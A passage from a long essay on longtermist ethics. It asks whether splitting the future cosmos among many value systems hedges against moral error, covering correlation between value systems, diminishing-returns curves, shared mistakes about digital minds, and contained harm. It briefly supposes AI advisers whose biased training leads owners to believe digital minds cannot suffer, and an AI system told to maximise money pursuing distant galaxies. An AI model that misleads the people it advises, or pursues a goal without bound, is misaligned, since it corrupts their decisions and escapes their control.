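*Stratified Utopia* (2025) develops this into a picture of the whole cosmos arranged in concentric layers. It distinguishes mundane values from exotic ones. Mundane values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, are satiable and concern the near future and familiar physical things. Exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing, are linear and do not depend on place, time or whether a mind is biological or digital. The innermost layer is today's world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Layers further out contain people who live for centuries, then redesigned bodies, then simulated worlds. The outermost layers contain matter arranged to produce as much of some abstract good as possible, perhaps with nobody we would recognise as a person.

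An example shows why holders of the two kinds of values might agree to this. Suppose the nearby resources together are worth 100 points on mundane values and 1 on exotic ones, while the distant resources are worth 1 and 100. If each side starts with half of everything, each has 50.5 points. If they swap until one side holds everything nearby and the other everything distant, each has 100. The author expects a market or a negotiation to end this way. A war might too, if each side fought hardest for what it wanted most, and a single ruler who held both kinds of values might choose the same division. The prediction about war is the weakest of these. A commenter on the essay expected any real war to end with one side taking everything, and a side with linear values would have little reason to stop at the edge of the Milky Way unless capturing it took a lot of resources.

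The author puts the chance of a stratified utopia at about 5%, by multiplying guesses for four premises:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Resources go to the values that want them most | 75% |
| Mundane and exotic values have comparable influence | 50% |
| They still want different resources when the division happens | 45% |
| The division lasts | 30% |

In a reply to the same commenter, the author puts the probability of this future at 5–10% and accepts that the essay began with an attractive future and then looked for reasons to expect it. The probability is low partly because the future described is so specific. A good hedge wouldn't need mundane and exotic values to have comparable influence, since a weak group with modest wants could still end up with a galaxy. But it would need the division to last, which is the premise the author trusts least.

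The essay also lists ways in which mundane values might stop being satiable. Someone with ordinary wants could tell an AI system to make as much money as possible, and the system might then pursue distant galaxies on their behalf. People who want to be richer than their neighbours might collect galaxies for status, although the author suspects they would compete for scarce land near Earth, since distant stars would be cheap. The author's evidence that mundane values are satiable comes from introspection. When the author imagines a universe ten times larger, the part of them that enjoys weekend parties is no happier. The author admits people may think differently about an abstract universe than about a real choice.

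Value systems that want little can still conflict. Some people would mourn if nobody ever rebuilt the Jewish Temple on the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, and others would mourn if somebody destroyed the Al-Aqsa Mosque to make room for it. Either want could be fully satisfied alone, but extra galaxies would not help satisfy both because they concern the same site.

### Hybrid goods and the limits of trade

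Two groups that want the same galaxies may still find a compromise that is better than a split, as in Zanetti's example. Forethought calls such a compromise a hybrid good, and calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources could almost fully satisfy both. For example, hedonists, who care only about bliss, and people who care mainly about wisdom could agree to create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. For two linear views with equal shares, any hybrid that achieves more than half of the possible value on both views is better than a split.

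Such hybrids may be rare when both views are linear and have very specific aims. On a linear view, the best future repeats the most valuable arrangement of matter, that view's valorium, as often as possible. This might be a sugar-cube-sized computer running a brief experience of bliss on one view, and a planet whose civilisation lasts for an epoch on another. The two groups could build some of each, but that would just split the resources between them. Swapping galaxies wouldn't help if both groups valued every galaxy equally, because one group could gain a galaxy only if the other lost one.

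Similar values can make trade harder. In an example from *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each probably gain more by trading with Claudia than with each other, because nobody can dedicate the same act of worship to both gods.

Trade with satiable groups would still change who held the distant galaxies. Forethought roughly guesses that if one in a thousand people had altruistic preferences at the time of bargaining, about one in a hundred people with roughly linear preferences would be altruists. Once the satiable groups had sold their distant claims, altruists might hold ten times their original share, but 99% of those galaxies would still belong to people with other aims.

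Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* is more optimistic about trade between linear views. It proposes that groups stop making things only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, and jointly fund something everybody values, called consensium. Suppose each of a hundred groups can use its resources to produce either 1 unit of value by its own standards alone or 0.5 units by everyone's standards. Each group gets 1 unit if they all choose the private good and 50 if they all choose consensium. But any single group could gain another 0.5 units by going back to its private project, so the groups would need an enforceable agreement. That agreement would not protect against moral error if consensium were worthless on the correct view.

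### The rest of the universe

Anyone who thinks that value levels off has to decide what the curve applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, the total includes everyone who has ever lived and any aliens, and humanity's future only adds to it. Suppose value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and the best use of every resource humanity can reach would add 1 unit of good. If nothing else existed, using half of those resources that well would add 71% as much value as using all of them. If the rest of the universe already contained 1 unit, half would add 54% as much. If it contained 100 units, half would add 50.06% as much, because humanity would then affect only a short, almost straight stretch of the curve.

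Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove results of this kind for several theories of value. Average utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by average wellbeing. Suppose *Z* individuals exist whatever humanity does, with an average wellbeing of 0, and humanity can add *n* people who each have wellbeing *w*. The new average is

w × n/(Z + n).

If *Z* is tiny compared with *n*, the average is close to *w* however many people humanity adds. If *Z* is enormous, the average is close to *w* × *n*/*Z*, which doubles when *n* doubles. Tarsney and Thomas prove that variable-value views, on which each extra life adds less value as the population grows, also behave like a linear view when the background population is large enough. This view values each added life by how far its wellbeing exceeds the background average.

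They also estimate the size of the real background. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs adds about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ individuals, and counting vertebrates over 500 million years adds about 5 × 10²⁰. Weighting each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex makes a mouse count for less than a person. Even with that weighting, and with all non-human mammals treated as mice, the mammals count for as much as 2.3 × 10¹³ people.

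These numbers are large compared with today's population, but not compared with the population of a settled cosmos. For illustration, Tarsney and Thomas assume 10¹⁷ future people. With a background population of 10²⁰, half of the future people would raise the average by just over half as much as all of them would. With a background of 10¹³, half would achieve 99.99% of the full effect. So average utilitarianism is close to linear only if the background is larger than the future population. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² lives of a century each. All the vertebrates that have ever lived on Earth would be a negligible background for that many people. The objection therefore depends on the existence of alien civilisations, probably a great many. They may well exist, since the universe probably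 extends far beyond what we can observe, but nobody has detected one.

Not every curve straightens out, either. Suppose each additional unit of good closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to an upper bound, so that the value of a total *x* is 1 − e^(−x/c), where *c* sets how quickly the curve flattens. Against a background of *B*, humanity's contribution of *x* adds

e^(−B/c) × (1 − e^(−x/c)).

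The background shrinks the value of everything humanity might do by the same factor, so half the cosmos still achieves the same fraction of the value that the whole would. The hyperbolic tangent, MacAskill and Assadi's example of a bounded function, behaves almost the same way near its bound. A view like this remains satiable in a crowded universe. But if the background is much larger than *c*, nothing humanity does makes any real difference on that view, so anyone who compares stakes between views would give it almost no weight.

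A defender of diminishing returns could reply that people should count only what they can affect. Tarsney and Thomas find it hard to see why an act that makes the world worse overall should count as good because it improves the part the agent can affect. They also show that this restriction can bring people with identical values into conflict. Suppose two people each want the highest average wellbeing among those who live after they act. The first must create either someone with wellbeing 0, who will be gone before the second acts, or someone with wellbeing −1, who will live later. The second will then create either three people with wellbeing 5 or one with wellbeing 6.

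If the first person chooses wellbeing 0, the second will create the one person at 6, and the new lives will average 3. If the first chooses −1, the second will create three people at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the new lives will average 3.5. The first person therefore creates the bad life. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three at 5, which average 3.75.

MacAskill adds that a view that limits how much difference humanity can make may rank one gamble above another even if the lower-ranked gamble gives the universe a better chance of reaching every level of value. These are serious problems, but someone who is sure that common-sense utopia is nearly ideal may find them easier to accept than the claim that its merits depend on how many aliens there are.

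Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory that MacAskill developed while working with Tarsney, applies the curve to kinds of lives instead of to the total. As MacAskill summarises it in *The saturation view: some responses*, near-duplicates of existing lives or experiences add less and less value, tending towards a limit. The theory implies that distant aliens would reduce the value of a human life only if their lives were similar enough to it, and that filling every galaxy with copies of the best possible life would waste most of the cosmos. A divided future would probably contain more kinds of lives than a future with one value system that placed no value on variety. But people who shared a single value system could create that variety deliberately if they accepted the theory, so it favours diversity of lives more clearly than diversity of values.

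### Wants that grow with wealth

Whether a split raises expected value depends on how value grows with the size of a share, according to the correct moral view. Groups' willingness to agree to a split depends instead on what they want, which may change as they get richer.

MacAskill and Assadi discuss people whose selfish wants level off but who also have a weaker, linear want. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is ln(*x*) + *y*/1,000, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on a cause. An extra unit adds about 1/*x* if she spends it on herself and 1/1,000 if she spends it on the cause, so she spends nothing on the cause until *x* reaches 1,000. Until then, she looks like someone with only satiable wants. If her wealth grows to a billion, she still spends 1,000 on herself, and the cause gets the other 99.9999%. Forethought expects decision-makers after the arrival of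 very capable AI to be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Many who now seem content with a good life near Earth might then compete for galaxies.

Linear wants can be selfish. Someone might want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can. Some wants can be satisfied when one person has them but not when many do. If only one person wants to be the richest in the world, that person can reach the goal and stop, but if a thousand people want it, they may never stop competing.

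The behaviour of today's rich is weak evidence about whether value levels off as a share grows. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Great wealth evidently doesn't make most people spend mainly on others, but it may still make them want more of something else. Reflecting on their values with the help of advanced AI could also make people want more, since it may make them more likely to adopt linear views.

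If the common-sense view were correct, a small share would still achieve nearly everything that mattered, even if the view's adherents came to want galaxies. But they would no longer give up the rest for little in return, so the linear views would get less. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure could therefore give very different results at different times. Many people might be satisfied with goods close to home if they made a deal today, but once they had become very rich, their remaining wants might all be linear. An early deal could leave more for linear views, but it would also bind people who hadn't yet discovered what they would want.

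### When a near miss is worth very little

Hybrid goods and other compromises are attractive only if a nearly right use of resources has nearly the full value. The valorium example relied on the opposite assumption, which MacAskill and Assadi call Extremity of the Best. Roughly, this is the claim that the very best uses of resources are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as the other good uses people are likely to choose. If so, a society of wise and blissful beings might achieve only a thousandth of the possible value on each of two views, whereas an even split of resources would achieve half on each.

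In MacAskill's simple model of how this could happen, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A compromise that scores 80% on each of five factors is worth about 33% of the best possible future (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and one that scores 50% on each is worth about 3%.

The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey that asked people to compare their two most intense experiences, more than half said the first was at least twice as intense as the second. But sensations of light, sound and weight grow roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

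MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a person choosing between two options. She can have ten years that are all as good as the best moments of her life so far, or a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years of nothing good or bad. If the best possible experience is more than a thousand times better, the gamble has the higher expected value. The guarantee seems to them better, or at least not clearly worse. But people may be unable to imagine experiences that would not have helped their ancestors reproduce. An animal can lose its whole chance of reproducing within minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time, so there was more evolutionary pressure for intense pain than for intense joy. Other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

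If Extremity of the Best is true, a satiable view can make up for inefficiency with scale. If it needs one galaxy used perfectly, a thousand galaxies used a thousandth as well would also satisfy it, and that is only one in 20 million of the galaxies within reach. A linear view can't make up for inefficiency this way, because it already needs every galaxy. If its adherents held 30% of the cosmos but devoted only a tenth of their share to the best use, and the rest to uses a thousand times less valuable, they would achieve about 3% of the possible value.

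People who share a value system might lose just as much by disagreeing among themselves. Forethought points out that two people could both accept classical utilitarianism and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. If futures that come close to the best one are worth little, only a small part of a large share held by self-described utilitarians might be used well.

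## Do value systems fail independently?

People who share a value system may waste much of their own share by disagreeing about the details, but a false belief held across different value systems may waste every share at once. The earlier portfolio calculations left out the second danger because they treated each value system's chance of turning out good as independent.

### How correlation weakens a hedge

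Suppose *n* value systems hold equal shares. Let s² be the variance of the outcome if one of them controlled everything. Let *r* be the correlation between any two, which is 1 if they always succeed and fail together and 0 if their results are unrelated. In a divided future, each value system contributes a variance of s²/n², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of rs²/n². Adding these up gives

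variance = s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r].

As *n* grows, the first term in the brackets vanishes and the second approaches *r*. If *r* is positive, no number of shares can bring the variance below *rs*². In the earlier example, a hundred independent value systems, each with a 10% chance of being good, cut the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.03. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred would cut it only to 0.137, and a million only to 0.134.

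The effective number of value systems is the number of independent ones that would give the same variance. Dividing s² by the variance gives

effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand value systems protect about as well as five independent ones, because their effective number is 1,000/200.8. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, no matter how many systems there are.

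| Value systems | Effective number if r = 0.05 | If r = 0.2 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

Similar limits apply when advisers share blind spots. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on its precision tend to be very low.

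Economic forecasters provide a well-measured example. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, took forecasts from a quarterly American survey that began in 1968 and averaged the errors of randomly chosen groups of one to twenty forecasters. Most of the improvement came from the first five. The average squared error then levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. These levels correspond to correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 between forecasters' errors, so averaging even an unlimited number of forecasters would reduce the squared error less than averaging two independent ones. Diebold and colleagues attribute the correlation to overlapping information. Averaging helped more with inflation because the forecasts differed more.

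These figures don't transfer directly to morality. Some of the forecasters' shared error probably comes from events that nobody could have predicted. Forecasters also find out fairly soon how wrong they were, whereas a civilisation might never learn that it had wasted a galaxy.

The same correlation is also compatible with very different chances of total failure. Suppose a hundred value systems each have a 10% chance of being good, with a correlation of 0.2. There might be a 64% chance that a shared mistake ruins all of them and the future achieves nothing, and otherwise a 28% chance for each of being good. Alternatively, there might be an 88% chance of poor conditions, in which each value system has a 5% chance of being good, and a 12% chance of favourable conditions, in which each has a 46% chance. The future then has only about a 0.5% chance of achieving nothing. Someone who wants insurance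 against a future that achieves nothing should therefore worry most about mistakes that would ruin every value system.

The expected value is 10% in both cases, so a risk-neutral observer who thinks value is linear has no reason to mind the correlation, but one who thinks returns diminish does. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the fraction that turns out good. The expected value is then 0.10 with a single value system, about 0.31 with a hundred independent ones, and about 0.19 with a hundred that have a 64% risk of a shared mistake.

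Failures can also be negatively correlated, as they were in the earlier model of three rival views. Equal shares were certain to yield a third of the possible value in that model because it assumed that one of the views was correct. If there is a 40% chance that none of them is, equal shares have a 40% chance of yielding nothing, and dividing the cosmos more finely among the same three views doesn't reduce that chance.

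### Where shared errors come from

All human value systems come from one species, so they could share mistaken intuitions. In *No Easy Eutopia*, one of the *Better Futures* essays, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people don't find it intuitive that a society would be better simply for having more people in it. If total utilitarianism is correct, a civilisation that trusted this intuition could miss most of the possible value even if everyone in it were content. The opposite mistake is possible if a critical-level view is correct. Such views count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, so a future full of happy but very short lives could be worse than a future with no lives at all.

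Moral progress has also depended heavily on victims who spoke up. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* credits much of the decline of discrimination and cruelty to the protests, strikes and arguments of the people who suffered from them. Chickens and people who never exist can't protest. Engineers could also design digital minds that enjoy their servitude and so don't object to it, even if it is wrong. If value systems improve mostly in response to complaints, they may all neglect these groups.

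Pressure to conform can spread errors as easily as truths. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Political pressure started that change of mind, whether or not polygamy is wrong. Groups that had to trade and negotiate before settling space might face similar pressure.

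The correlation would probably be higher still if the people dividing the cosmos all came from one company or government. *The value of moral diversity* models powerholders as if they differed from one another as much as randomly chosen people do, which Forethought considers an especially serious limitation when there are few of them. Ten officials from one administration, with a correlation of 0.8, would have an effective number of 1.22. Adding ninety colleagues would raise it only to 1.25. Instead replacing five of the original ten with people from a rival institution, also correlated at 0.8 with one another but uncorrelated with the remaining five, would raise it to 2.4.

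Even if groups start with very different values, the fastest-growing ones may crowd out the rest. If one group's resources grow by 3% a year and everyone else's by 2%, the ratio of its resources to theirs grows about 17,000-fold over a thousand years. The group could start with a ten-thousandth of all resources and end up with more than 60%. Forethought describes a hopeful version in which people who care about future generations save more and have more children, so altruism spreads. But a group can be extremely patient and also selfish or misguided. *The value of moral diversity* describes hypothetical "locusts", who value expanding through space as fast as possible for its own sake. Allocating resources early would leave less time for such selection, unless the allocation were an open race, which the locusts would be well placed to win.

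Shared factual mistakes may be the hardest to diversify against, because people with very different values can make the same one. For example, nobody can directly observe whether a machine has experiences. People who value bliss and people who value loving friendships might both fill their galaxies with digital minds, and both would get little of what they wanted if those minds felt nothing. They might also make the opposite mistake and treat conscious machines as tools. Owners would have a motive to believe that their digital workers couldn't suffer, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI advisers with biased training might encourage that belief. If every group consulted the same adviser, a single flaw in its training could mislead them all.

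### How one neglected factor could spoil every share

A single shared mistake does the most damage if the value of a future is the product of several factors, as in MacAskill's model of why near misses might be worth little. In an example from *No Easy Eutopia*, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021.

Suppose a thousand groups with different value systems hold equal shares of the future, and the fraction of possible value each achieves is the product of its scores on five factors. The groups differ widely on four of them, and the product of those four scores averages 0.5. But every group neglects digital minds and scores 0.03 on the fifth. The future then achieves 0.5 × 0.03 = 1.5% of the possible value. Even a group with perfect scores on the other four factors achieves only 3% of what its share could yield.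 If a tenth of the groups scored 1 on the fifth factor instead, the total would rise to about 6.4%, and that tenth would supply nearly four-fifths of it.

In a more general version of the model, each factor's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average score is still 0.5, but the expected value of the future is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each value system draws all five scores separately, the value systems are uncorrelated. If they all share one score and draw the other four separately, the correlation is about 0.10, and a thousand value systems have an effective number of less than ten. If they share two scores, the effective number is about four, so value systems could differ in most respects and still be a poor hedge.

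These results depend on multiplying the factors. If the value of a future were the average of its five scores, each share would lose at most a fifth of its potential value by neglecting digital minds completely. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication with an analogy to individual lives. Someone with good health, work and friendships but severe depression may have a life much closer to the median than to the best. The analogy is convincing for a misfortune that spoils everything else, but less so for a factor like diversity, because a world of happy, free people who were all alike might be disappointing but would hardly be worthless.

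### The case that a catastrophe is already under way

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. Williams uses the term for serious, large-scale wrongdoing with responsibility spread widely through society. The article addresses moral realists, but an anti-realist could similarly fear that nearly everyone is doing something she would condemn after enough reflection.

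One of Williams's two arguments is inductive. Nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots, and many of the people responsible were probably sincere. The Romans congratulated themselves for giving up human sacrifice while they still kept slaves and crucified people. The present generation is therefore very unlikely to be the first to get everything right.

The other argument is that small doubts add up. Suppose someone is 95% confident that each of fifteen practices, such as her society's treatment of prisoners or the foreign poor, isn't catastrophic. If the fifteen questions are independent, she should be only 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%, confident that none of the practices is catastrophic, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one is. That chance would be 75% if no two of the errors could occur together, in the way that punishments can't be both too harsh and too lenient. It would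 be lower than 54% if the errors had a common cause, because they would tend to occur together.

The inductive argument is more relevant to a divided future. Ancient societies with very different religions and governments accepted slavery, so dividing the world among them would have given little protection against it. Division would have helped more against human sacrifice, which some societies abandoned long before others.

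Most of the wrongs in Williams's second argument are openly disputed, and a divided future might deal with these fairly well. Williams doubts that a single society can hedge against each possible wrong separately. It may be fighting too many wars or too few, and no policy is safe against both errors. It also can't use the same resources to guard against every wrong. In a divided future, different groups could take opposite sides of a dispute, each with its own resources, so at least some of the cosmos would avoid each error.

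Nobody can take precautions against a mistake that nobody has considered. In Williams's deliberately strange example, the connection between the two halves of the brain might allow a dominant consciousness in one half to give orders to a subordinate one in the other. If so, there may be about as many unnoticed victims as there are people. Almost every value system has ignored them, so dividing the cosmos among those systems would not help the victims.

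### Would reflection drive values apart?

Some of today's agreement may last only because people have done so little moral reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* compares this to two people who set off from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. People with different values also agree on health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement could weaken once everyone has plenty of both and can pursue what they ultimately care about. For example, some people might remain biologically human, while others turn themselves into many kinds of digital minds.

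Anti-realists have a further reason to expect divergence. If there are no moral facts, each person's conclusions depend on where she starts and how she chooses to reflect. She must decide how much to trust her intuitions when they conflict with a simpler theory, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far she is willing to move from her present values. Correcting her factual errors and inconsistencies doesn't settle these choices, so other people could reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions.

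Divergence would lower the correlation between value systems, but it could also make each of them less likely to be good. An anti-realist's standard of correctness is the view she would reach on reflection, and if people's reflections scatter in all directions, most will end up far from that view. Suppose this removes all correlation but lowers each value system's chance of being good from 10% to 0.1%. With a hundred value systems, the expected value is then only a thousandth of the best possible, and there is a 90% chance that none of the hundred is good, even though the low standard deviation, about 0.003, makes the division look very safe.

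Moral realists can hope that reflection leads people to the truth. This would also make value systems highly correlated, but the correlation would be welcome. Suppose they all converge on one view that has a 90% chance of being correct. The effective number of value systems falls to one, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A dictator with a 10% chance of being right would give the same variance but only one-ninth of the expected value.

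It is hard to tell from agreement alone whether people are converging on the truth. Surveys suggest that values become more secular and more focused on self-expression as societies grow richer. People whose values come from this shift will naturally see it as progress, but it might instead reflect which countries industrialised first, who won the Second World War, or which values suit a modern economy. Agreement would be better evidence if people reached it from different starting points without pressing one another to conform. Even then, people might not act on the values they agreed on. Forethought points out that if moral beliefs strongly motivate people, they may avoid learning inconvenient truths, and if not, they may learn them and carry on as before.

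### Paying others to correct a neglect

If most value systems neglect the same thing, a minority that notices may still keep this from ruining most of the cosmos by paying the others to correct it. Forethought's example is the welfare of digital minds. Suppose treating these minds well would take 1% of the resources of the groups that don't care about them. A minority with 2% of the cosmos could compensate those groups fully with about half of what it owns. In the example with five factors, this could raise everyone else's score on the neglected factor from 0.03 to nearly 1, and the value of the future from about 2.5% of the best possible to almost 50%.

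The minority's influence on the other groups would then matter far more than anything it could do with its own share. But the method works only if the correction requires little sacrifice from the others, the agreements hold, and the minority has some power to begin with. It would be much harder to make a deal in which people who value pristine space fill it with happy minds, because they would have to give up what they care about most. Somebody also has to notice the neglect before anyone can offer a deal. Having more value systems makes this more likely, but only if some of them lead people to examine issues that the others overlook.

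### Reflecting before dividing

Dividing the future among more value systems doesn't protect against a mistake that all of them make. In the example with a 64% risk of a shared mistake, going from a hundred value systems to a million would leave that risk unchanged. If a period of reflection halved the risk, the expected value would rise from 10% to about 19%. By Ord's estimate, the loss of galaxies from such a delay would be trivial. The greater dangers are that a catastrophe could strike or somebody could seize power in the meantime.

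Reflection may also work best on errors that groups with very different values could share, which are the errors that division handles worst. For example, research might reveal which machines are conscious, and argument can expose an inconsistency that everyone has overlooked. The disagreements that remain after such corrections are more likely to be about values themselves, which separate shares can hedge. This is a good reason to reflect first and divide afterwards.

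Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, describes the kind of society that could do this. A viatopia is an intermediate state on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to the high ground that lost travellers climb to survey the terrain before they know where to go. One possible viatopia is the "long reflection" that he and Ord have promoted, a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a flourishing society would be.

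MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and aim for it, but past utopias often look appalling to later generations. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives them little guidance on priorities if superintelligent AI creates many huge problems at once. His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes a very low risk of catastrophe, a wide range of possible futures still open, debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

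In 2015, Williams had similarly recommended faster intellectual progress and a society flexible enough to act on what it learns. Doing as little as possible wouldn't be safe, because a society that did so would help nobody and learn nothing. Williams's example of dangerous inflexibility is the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 in the hope of preventing a civil war. If enough states had ratified it, the federal government would have had no power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have changed this. A permanent division of the galaxies, made to prevent a war over them, could likewise make a moral mistake permanent.

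Williams suggests that laws should expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. Claims to galaxies could expire too, but if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, nobody may be able to remove holders whose claims have expired. Delaying the claims would be safer than relying on ending them later.

If every group used the same method during a period of reflection, a flaw in that method could leave them all with the same mistake and more confidence in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a society could become so anxious about moral error that it stifled the openness it needed for progress. Groups could reduce these dangers by reflecting separately, with different methods and different AI advisers, before comparing their conclusions. They would also need to argue with equals, since a lone ruler might hear only from people and AIs that agreed with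 them. But all the groups would have to wait, because any group that left early could claim the galaxies whose use the others were still debating.

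## Does harm stay within the share of those who cause it?

No matter how long people reflect before dividing the cosmos, some of the groups that settle it may do things that are terrible according to the correct moral view. Vacuum decay and similar dangers would destroy every group's share, but a group could also fill only its own galaxies with suffering. This would still lower the value of the future, and a group that knew how much others hated such suffering could use the threat of it to extort them.

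### When harm stays contained

Suppose a fraction *h* of value systems would do evil with any resources they controlled, and the rest would do good. A cosmos used entirely for good is worth 1 and a cosmos used entirely for evil is worth −*w*, so *w* is the weight of evil relative to good. If one value system picked at random controls everything, the future is worth 1 with probability 1 − *h* and −*w* with probability *h*. If many value systems hold equal shares, close to a fraction *h* of the cosmos goes to evil and the rest to good. When good and bad are both linear in resources, the expected value in either case is

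EV = (1 − h) − wh.

If *h* is 0.01, dividing the cosmos among a thousand independent value systems replaces a 1% chance of a wholly terrible future with a near certainty that about 1% of the future is terrible. The chance that none of the thousand is evil is about 1 in 23,000. A risk-neutral observer would be indifferent. Someone who most fears a cosmos with nothing good in it would divide, while someone who can't accept even one galaxy of torture would choose a single value system, which has a 99% chance of avoiding torture entirely.

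If evil counts the same as good, both futures have an expected value of 0.98. If evil counts a hundred times as much, the expected value is 1 − 101*h*, which is negative once *h* passes about 1%. The observer should then prefer an empty cosmos to either arrangement. If only a tenth of value systems do any good, as in the earlier portfolio example, that threshold falls to 0.1%.

An observer may have to use a large *w* even if she doubts that evil outweighs good. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe someone with equal credence in three utilitarian views. The best possible future is worth 1 on all three, while the worst is worth −1 on two and −10,000 on the third. Averaged across the views, the worst future is worth −3,334, so a 0.03% chance of it is enough to cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future. This result depends on giving the best future the same value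 on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call an arbitrary choice.

The size of *h* is hard to estimate. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi expect that some future actors will try to maximise the bad, but far fewer than will try to maximise the good. Much of the harm might instead come from groups with other aims. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik 2011) describes several ways this could happen. Settlers might spread wild animals to new planets. Scientists might simulate evolution on countless imaginary worlds, where most of the simulated animals might die painfully soon after birth. Some useful computer programs might resemble our brains' pain systems closely enough to suffer.

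Tomasik puts the chance that space settlement would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. Life on a planet captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run vastly more minds. Total suffering would then rise unless very little of that activity involved suffering. This estimate leaves out happiness, so a future could fit the prediction and still be wonderful on most views. But the argument suggests that *h* may be better understood as a fraction of resources than of groups. If a single ruler would devote 1% of resources to simulations that suffered, and so would every group, dividing the cosmos wouldn't change the outcome.

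### Counting goods and bads separately

Single-view and divided futures stop being equally good, on average, once value levels off. Anyone who thinks that goods have an upper limit also needs a way to combine them with bads, and Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two. To count them jointly, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the curve to what is left. To count them separately, we apply a curve to each and then subtract. If *g* is the amount of good, *b* the amount of bad, and *f* a curve that levels off,

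joint value = f(g − b) and separate value = f(g) − f(b).

Suppose *f*(*x*) is 1 − e^(−x), and one mixture has ten units of good and one of bad, while a second has five units of good and none of bad. If good and bad are counted jointly, the first mixture is worth 0.9999 and the second 0.993. If they are counted separately, the first is worth only 0.37, because a single unit of bad is already 63% of the way to the limit.

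The next table returns to the example in which 1% of value systems would do evil and evil counts the same as good.

| How value grows | Single-view future | Divided future |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and bads both linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Both level off quickly, counted jointly | 0.98 | about 1 |
| Both level off quickly, counted separately | 0.98 | about 0 |
| Goods linear, badness grows with the square of its share | 0.98 | 0.99 |

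With separate counting, 99% of the cosmos achieves nearly all the possible good, 1% achieves nearly all the possible bad, and the two cancel. The single-view future does much better because it has a 99% chance of containing no evil. The result depends heavily on how quickly value levels off. If value reaches 63% of its limit at a tenth of the cosmos, the divided future is still worth about 0.90. If it reaches that level at a hundredth of the cosmos, the divided future is worth 0.37, and at a thousandth, almost nothing.

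The views that gain most from division when every group means well can also lose most from it when one group doesn't. If the Milky Way alone would satisfy such a view, a second galaxy full of suffering could undo nearly all the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill go further and suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star is at least half as good as the best possible future. If good and bad are counted separately, one star system of suffering would prevent a civilisation spread over 10²² stars from achieving half of the possible value. One star in 10²² is the same share as four millionths of a cent out of the world's $400 trillion of wealth.

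Such a strict standard is also a problem for the single-view future, whose value of 0.98 assumes that a good ruler creates nothing bad. A well-meaning ruler who ran one star system's worth of simulations that suffered would also fall short. If Tomasik is right that a civilisation could easily cause suffering by accident, perhaps no large future would meet the standard.

Joint counting is more forgiving but has a strange implication. Suppose that *N* galaxies of good balance one galaxy of bad. A million galaxies of bad and *N* million galaxies of good together are then worth nothing, but adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make the total nearly as good as possible. Separate counting also has a problem if badness has a lower limit, because in a world close to that limit, a small amount of good would justify adding any amount of suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude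 that if goods have an upper limit, the least implausible option may be to count bads separately and give them no limit.

### Is there a limit to how bad things can get?

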